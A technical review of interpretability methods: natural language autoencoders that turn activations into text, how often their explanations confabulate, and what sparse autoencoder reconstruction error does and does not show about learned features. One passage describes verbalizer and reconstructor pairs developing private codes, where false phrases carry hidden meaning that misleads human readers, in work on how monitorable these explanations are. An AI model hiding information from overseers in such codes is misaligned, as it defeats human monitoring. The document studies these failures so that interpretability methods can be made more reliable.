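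A length limit also makes training remove filler. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which every text initially ended with the same sentence. Under a limit of 150 tokens, training removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps, because a constant sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor. Irrelevant content can also make reconstruction worse. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that in tests on Gemma 3 12B, replacing a paragraph with one from a random other text consistently hurt more than deleting it.

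### Quoting the input

Because the reconstructor contains many of the target model's own layers, the verbalizer could copy the input text and the reconstructor could recompute the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some verbatim quotes, but they point out that the verbalizer can't copy the whole input because they train on activations from contexts longer than the 500-token limit.

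But a short quote from the input can be enough to get most of the reconstruction score. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing reported a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the input and no description. It reached an explained variance of 0.64 on new documents. By the estimate above, 12 tokens of English hold about 50 bits, which would specify only two or three latents in a sparse code. The reconstructor can recover more from the same number of bits because it has already learned how the model processes text.

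They ran this check because of a variant whose verbalizer receives the activations at 12 consecutive positions and whose reconstructor must recover the last of them. This variant's texts copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the input. They reached an explained variance of about 0.8, compared with 0.64 for the last 12 tokens alone. The standard version, which receives a single activation, copied only 2.8 tokens in a row. It evidently doesn't depend on long quotes, though it could still be paraphrasing the most recent words. For this layer, at least, an explained variance of 0.64 is no evidence that a text describes anything beyond the last few words of the input.

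Two other experiments show that verbalizers extract more from an activation than the input text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Given identical input text, three such models produced activations that the same verbalizer described in three different ways. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did arithmetic on activations, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". No input text had produced the resulting vectors, but 80 to 87% of the descriptions contained the word that completed the analogy. Neither experiment shows how much of the explained variance comes from this additional information.

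More training can make the texts less useful while the reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the texts revealed the method behind a mathematical answer or the period in which a book was written. Scores on both tests rose during the first 100 steps and then fell, although the reward kept rising. The researchers suggest that training replaces this information with content that helps the reconstructor more, possibly repetition of the input.

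### False details in texts that reconstruct well

The texts often contain false details. In one of Anthropic's examples, the input was a couplet about a rabbit and a carrot, but the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the couplet.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common confabulation is in these texts. A language model split each text into claims and checked them against the input. For the four released autoencoders, the input contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims. The texts were still informative, since a judge given only the text picked the true continuation of the input from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

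They also retrained autoencoders on three open models and tracked them over time. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects rose with explained variance (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). This is weak evidence that better reconstruction requires more false claims, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders stayed roughly flat.

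False claims can survive training because many of them hardly affect the reconstruction. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took texts from the released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test is insensitive. In a related control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction stayed good after paraphrasing and became much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend more on the general subject than on specific facts.

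A false detail can also help the reconstruction if it is close to the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing true claims hurt the reconstruction most, and that removing false but related claims hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the input contains the surname Grizzell, while the text has "Gellell" and "Ellzell". The similar spelling of these wrong names may still improve the reconstruction.

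The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which a false phrase reliably stands for something else. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial data with fully known content. A reconstructor that had never been trained on the pair's texts mostly ignored the coded phrases. Private codes seem to be a smaller problem in the released autoencoders, since paraphrasing does little damage. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found signs of a private code in the autoencoder for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

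Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the squared error itself. For activations of length one, the lowest expected error that any reconstructor can achieve from a text *z* is

$$2-2\,\|\mu(z)\|,$$

where μ(*z*) is the average of all activations that could have led to that text. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The word "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero. The error is 2 with or without the word, so the verbalizer gets no reward for using it.

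Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now helps. The table shows the share of claims that the input contradicts or doesn't support:

| Model | Released autoencoder | Retrained with squared error | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
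| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81% | 73% |

The texts stayed about as informative as before, but most of their claims are still unsupported. This is unsurprising because the new reward doesn't check claims against the input either.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld argued that good reconstruction can't establish that a text explains anything. They imagine a text that lists typical words on which the activation appears, such as "sorry", and then interprets the activation as a decision by the model to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list to find the right region of activation space. If so, the interpretation could be false or missing without changing the reconstruction error. If the interpretation does affect the error, it does so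 only by moving the reconstruction, whether or not it is true.

Denamganaï proves a more extreme version. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "true" and "false" in every text, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the activation. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would be misled. The supervised start and the KL penalty make such a swap unlikely in practice.

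Denamganaï also tested what readers can learn from real texts. Readers could often tell which conversation a text came from, but found it much harder to distinguish a true account of that conversation from a version with one or two altered claims. A language model reading the texts scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma on this second task, where 0% is no better than with a text from the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect ranking. The same model scored 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The test is demanding because a text of limited length has to leave out most details, but the results still support the distinction between identifying a conversation and describing it, since readers could do the first far better than the second from these texts.

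The best reply comes from experiments that change the text and observe the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a text suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and replaced the rabbit and its associated words with a mouse and matching ones. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it. That edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the text produced a direction that made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't introduce the word "odd". (The original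 behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.)

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words have an effect, but they point out that the evidence for this came from the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score. They are right that a different word that led to the same region would have scored equally well. Still, the edits changed the behaviour in the direction the ordinary meaning of the words predicts, which would be a strange coincidence if the reconstructor used those words only as arbitrary labels.

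Šekrst and Geld propose the same procedure as a test for individual claims. A researcher edits one claim and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

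## What reconstruction error can show about representations

If a few active latents can rebuild thousands of numbers, perhaps the network really does store its information as a few active features, each with its own direction. stefanhex, in *stefanhex's shortform*, describes having once considered this fairly solid evidence for sparse features. The argument has four steps:

1. A dictionary with few active latents reconstructs the activations accurately.
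2. Activations without sparse linear structure would not allow this, so the activations are sparse sums of directions.
3. The dictionary's directions are the ones that make up the activations.
4. The network learned those directions and computes with them.

Reconstruction error measures only how accurately an autoencoder reproduces activations, and it means little without a comparison. stefanhex tried k-means clustering, which doesn't represent activations as sums of features. It explained 72 to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders but less than better ones. An earlier version of this comparison was wrong because the published scores used a different definition of explained variance. stefanhex considers the result evidence neither for nor against sparse features. A commenter found that a TopK autoencoder on GPT-2 needed about four active latents to match the clustering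 score. Massive activations may explain part of that score, since a few clusters are enough to reconstruct the activations of a handful of extreme tokens.

### Random dictionaries

A stricter comparison keeps the sparse code but prevents the dictionary from learning. Korznikov and colleagues did this for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version they froze the decoder at random directions and trained only the rest. In another, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third version froze the encoder instead. The table shows BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 latents and 160 active:

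| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn with the activations' covariance | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn uniformly | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. Latents from the soft-frozen dictionary were nearly as easy to explain as trained ones (0.88 against 0.90).

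The 43% sounds like a lot for random directions, but a short calculation shows that almost any data would give it. The dot products of a centred activation *x* with random unit directions roughly follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. Suppose the encoder keeps the *k* largest, which average *m* standard deviations. The sum of those *k* directions, scaled as well as possible, then explains a share

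$$\frac{q}{1+q},\qquad q=\frac{k\,m^2}{d}$$

of the squared length of *x*. For the Gemma dictionary, *m* is about 3.15 and the share is 41%. For the Llama dictionary, with 131,072 latents and *d* = 4,096, it is 30%, and Korznikov and colleagues measured 27%. The calculation uses nothing about the activation except its number of dimensions, so pure noise would score the same. Roughly half of the trained dictionary's 85% is therefore no evidence of any structure.

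Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard metrics can't show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. This is well supported for probing and editing, where the trained dictionaries' advantage was statistically significant in only 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The advantage in explained variance was significant in all 30, so reconstruction error is the best of these metrics for detecting that a dictionary has learned *something*.

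The soft-frozen result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because those directions aren't fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in this space. Even when the required cosine was 0.95, which allows a cosine of 0.31 with such a feature, explained variance was 69%, recovering about 60% of the gap between the uniformly random and the trained dictionary. A small learned component therefore accounts for much of the improvement over random directions. Still, a decoder direction can be mostly random and belong to a dictionary that reconstructs well, which is a problem for anyone who wants to read features directly from the decoder.

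Random directions can even beat PCA. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows this on AlphaEarth, a set of 64-number descriptions of places on Earth. A code using 16 of 1,024 random directions explained 78% of the variance, while the first 16 principal components explained 70%. Trained dictionaries beat both. In Gemma, the random dictionary probably does worse than PCA, since *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that 130 components explain 70% of the variance in the middle layer. But the AlphaEarth result shows that beating PCA with the same number of coefficients doesn't require learned features.

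Some measures distinguish trained sparse autoencoders from untrained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents to labelled concepts in images, such as the attributes of birds. The matching scores were much lower for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations. However, the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on CKNNA, another measure in the paper, so researchers need to test each metric separately against an untrained autoencoder.

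### Noise with the right covariance

Researchers can test a dictionary by comparing it with random directions, but to test whether the activations have sparse structure, they need to train a normal dictionary on data without that structure.

In an early attempt to measure feature sparsity, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023, *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*) fitted sparse codes to the token embeddings of BERT, GPT-2 and other models. They estimated the number of active features roughly by dividing the sum of the coefficients by the largest one, which gives 5 if five features are active at equal strength. By this measure, the embeddings were much sparser than Gaussian noise. However, the noise had equal variance in every direction, so part of the difference may only reflect the unequal variances of real embeddings.

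The noise should therefore have the same covariance matrix *C* as the activations:

$$\tilde x=\bar x+C^{1/2}g,$$

where *g* is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. PCA gives exactly the same error on this noise as on the activations. A sparse autoencoder trained on both, with the same width, sparsity and number of training vectors, should do better on the activations if they have structure that the covariance misses. Drawing the *decoder directions* with the right covariance, as Korznikov and colleagues did, is a different control. Their score of 57% shows what random directions achieve on real activations. A dictionary trained on the noise could adapt to it and might do much better than random directions, so the gap between 57% and 85% can't all count as evidence for sparse features.

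The published controls described here don't include this comparison for language-model activations, which is surprising given how little it would cost.

A lower error on the activations than on Gaussian vectors could still have other explanations, because activations vary more in length and may form clusters. A second control can help account for the variation in length. It splits the activations into principal components and shuffles each component separately across tokens, which keeps the covariance and each component's distribution but destroys most of the dependence between components.

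If the autoencoder reconstructed the activations no better than the noise, the activations could still be sparse sums of features. Deng and colleagues point out that such sums start to look Gaussian when there are far more features than dimensions.

### Equal error, different latents

In practice, two dictionaries trained on the same data differ in many of their latents. If the activations really are sparse sums, each dictionary should contain the right directions, and the two should agree.

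In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets the initial weights. For dictionaries with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK dictionaries had less overlap across seeds than ReLU ones, even at the same sparsity. Reconstruction error barely reflects this kind of difference. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, changing the seed moved explained variance by less than one percentage point.

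*Beyond SAEs* (2026) measures error and agreement together, on the image model DINOv2. These are its results for five methods with about 32 active latents (a higher agreement score means that the latents of different runs match more closely):

| Method | Explained variance | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 96% | 0.88 |
| BatchTopK | 96% | 0.81 |
| ReLU | 93% | 0.75 |
| Matching pursuit | 96% | 0.69 |
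| Matryoshka | 95% | 0.67 |

Three methods have the same explained variance, but their agreement ranges from 0.69 to 0.88. (On a second agreement score, matching pursuit did much better, at 0.87.)

Dictionaries trained from different seeds can learn different latents without any of those latents being wrong. If a network had a million features and each dictionary had room for 131,000, two dictionaries could learn different sets of genuine features. Paulo and Belrose draw the more cautious conclusion that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

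Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more detailed defence. They estimated how likely each latent is to reappear in another run and found that the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but groups of them reflected the same low-dimensional subspaces from run to run.

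Three latents in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, reconstruct points spread evenly around a circle exactly as well as three at 60°, 180° and 300°. No latent in one set matches a latent in the other, but both sets span the same plane. For such data, the plane is a better candidate for what the network represents than any individual latent.

Even with a fixed dictionary, several sparse codes can represent the same activation equally well, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes. There is also no obvious correct number of active latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) varied the sparsity penalty and found that reconstruction error changed smoothly, without a bend. The paper interprets this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition. The evidence is weak, because the curve could also be smooth if the number of active features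 varied from token to token.

Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more useful latents. Delisle and Tan reduced the error of Qwen-2.5-7B's dictionary by a third by passing the first principal component around the autoencoder, but accuracy on four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model they tested.

### Random transformers

Even a correct list of directions might reflect the text more than anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries, with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 active, on five versions of each model:

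- the ordinary trained model
- a model whose weights are all Gaussian noise, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- the model as it was before training
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, in place of its embedding

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per dictionary, then used it to judge which marked tokens activated the latent. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores on this task overlapped for the trained and random models, while the control was near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Explained variance and the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction were also broadly similar for trained and random models, and often far lower for the control.

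Random layers can preserve sparse structure in their input. If an input is a sparse sum *Dz*, multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, which has the same sparse code with different directions. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that a random two-layer network can make its inputs look sparser, even when those inputs are Gaussian noise. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

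The size of the vocabulary probably matters too. Pythia has about 50,000 tokens, and the dictionaries for the 6.9B model have 262,144 latents, enough for several per token. A random network still passes each token's embedding along the residual stream, so a dictionary can reconstruct much of the activation from the token's identity alone. The control rules this out by giving a token a different vector each time it appears.

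The latents support this explanation. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low, and latents typically responded to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had many latents that responded to varied tokens and still had accurate explanations.

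The experiment shows that a low error and good average explanation scores are possible without learning. It doesn't show that dictionaries for trained models find nothing learned, as Heap and colleagues say explicitly. Bricken and colleagues, however, found that explanation scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues cite work on chess models in which dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks. To show that a network *uses* a direction, researchers need to change the direction and observe the effect, as in the experiments that deleted the "short" latent.

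### When the error doesn't go away

People also argue in the opposite direction. Engels and colleagues say the constant error in the fitted width laws is a concern for interpretability's more ambitious aims. A stronger but less certain conclusion would be that the network must represent nonlinearly whatever a wide dictionary can't reconstruct.

A linear representation can produce a large reconstruction error even without curvature or noise. In synthetic data from Korznikov and colleagues, every vector was an exact sparse sum of known directions, yet autoencoders of the correct width and sparsity left about 29% of the variance unexplained when feature frequencies varied widely.

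The measured error has three parts:

$$E_{\text{measured}}=E_{\text{best}}+(E_{\text{dict}}-E_{\text{best}})+(E_{\text{measured}}-E_{\text{dict}}).$$

Here $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error that any dictionary of this width and sparsity could reach, and $E_{\text{dict}}$ is the lowest error that the trained dictionary could reach with the best code for each activation. The first bracket is the error due to imperfect training, and the second is the error due to the encoder. Neither can be negative, so the measured error is an upper limit on $E_{\text{best}}$. A low measured error therefore proves that a good sparse code exists, but such a code may still exist when the measured error is high.

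Even a high $E_{\text{best}}$ wouldn't prove nonlinearity, because a linear representation can have more active features than the code allows active latents. Suppose each token activates 100 perpendicular features of equal strength. A dictionary with one latent per feature, but only 32 active per token, leaves 68% of the activation's squared length unexplained.

Training can have a large effect on reconstruction error. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log, describes a dictionary for Pythia-70M with eight active latents. With the network and the type of code unchanged, training the dictionary on 50 million tokens instead of 10 million cut its unexplained variance from 19% to 14% and raised the share of live latents from 13% to 44%.

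The choice of metric can reverse which model appears easier to reconstruct. With eight active latents, explained variance in the same log rose from 81% in Pythia-70M to 96% in Pythia-410M, while the average cosine between activation and reconstruction fell from 0.86 to 0.81. The larger model's activations had about 18 times as much variance per token, so its larger errors made up a smaller share of that variance.

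### Reading four curves for one layer

A researcher can study one layer by comparing several error curves. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements. They assume *d* = 2,304, and the PCA row uses the 1/*i* spectrum. "Coefficients" means the width for PCA and the nonlinear bottleneck, and the number of active latents for the sparse autoencoders. The sparse autoencoders have 65,536 latents in total. All errors are on held-out data.

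| Unexplained variance | 16 coefficients | 64 coefficients | 256 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 59% | 43% | 26% |
| Nonlinear bottleneck | 52% | 35% | 22% |
| Sparse autoencoder on covariance-matched noise | 50% | 33% | 19% |
| Sparse autoencoder on activations | 38% | 22% | 12% |

On activations, PCA has a reconstruction error of 43% and the sparse autoencoder has 22%. This 21-point gap is the one most likely to impress people, but 10 of those points don't require any structure beyond the covariance. On the noise, PCA would also have an error of 43%, while the sparse autoencoder has 33% because its code can choose directions separately for each vector.

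**The two sparse autoencoders (33% and 22%).** The other 11 points support structure beyond the covariance. Before accepting this, the researcher should check that both dictionaries have similar numbers of live latents and have trained for long enough, then repeat the test with shuffled components and compare with k-means. If the 11-point gap survives these checks, a sparse code is using real structure in the activations, which could be discrete features or curved surfaces covered by many latents. Repeating the comparison on a randomised copy of the network would show how much of the gap depends on what the network learned.

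The gap between the reconstruction errors of PCA (43%) and the nonlinear bottleneck (35%) suggests that the activations lie near something other than a single flat subspace. A curved surface could produce this gap, but so could sparse sums of fixed directions.

**The nonlinear bottleneck and the sparse autoencoder on activations (35% and 22%).** With 64 active latents, the sparse code also records *which* 64 of the 65,536 are active, information that can take up to 728 bits. The bottleneck doesn't have this information, so the gap between the two doesn't show that the representation is linear.

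A fairer test of linearity is to keep the sparse code fixed and train a nonlinear decoder on it. If the error on held-out tokens fell from 22% to, say, 15%, some of the original error came from the linear decoder. That would support curvature only if a more mundane explanation could be ruled out, that the encoder gives the active latents the wrong strengths and the new decoder corrects them.
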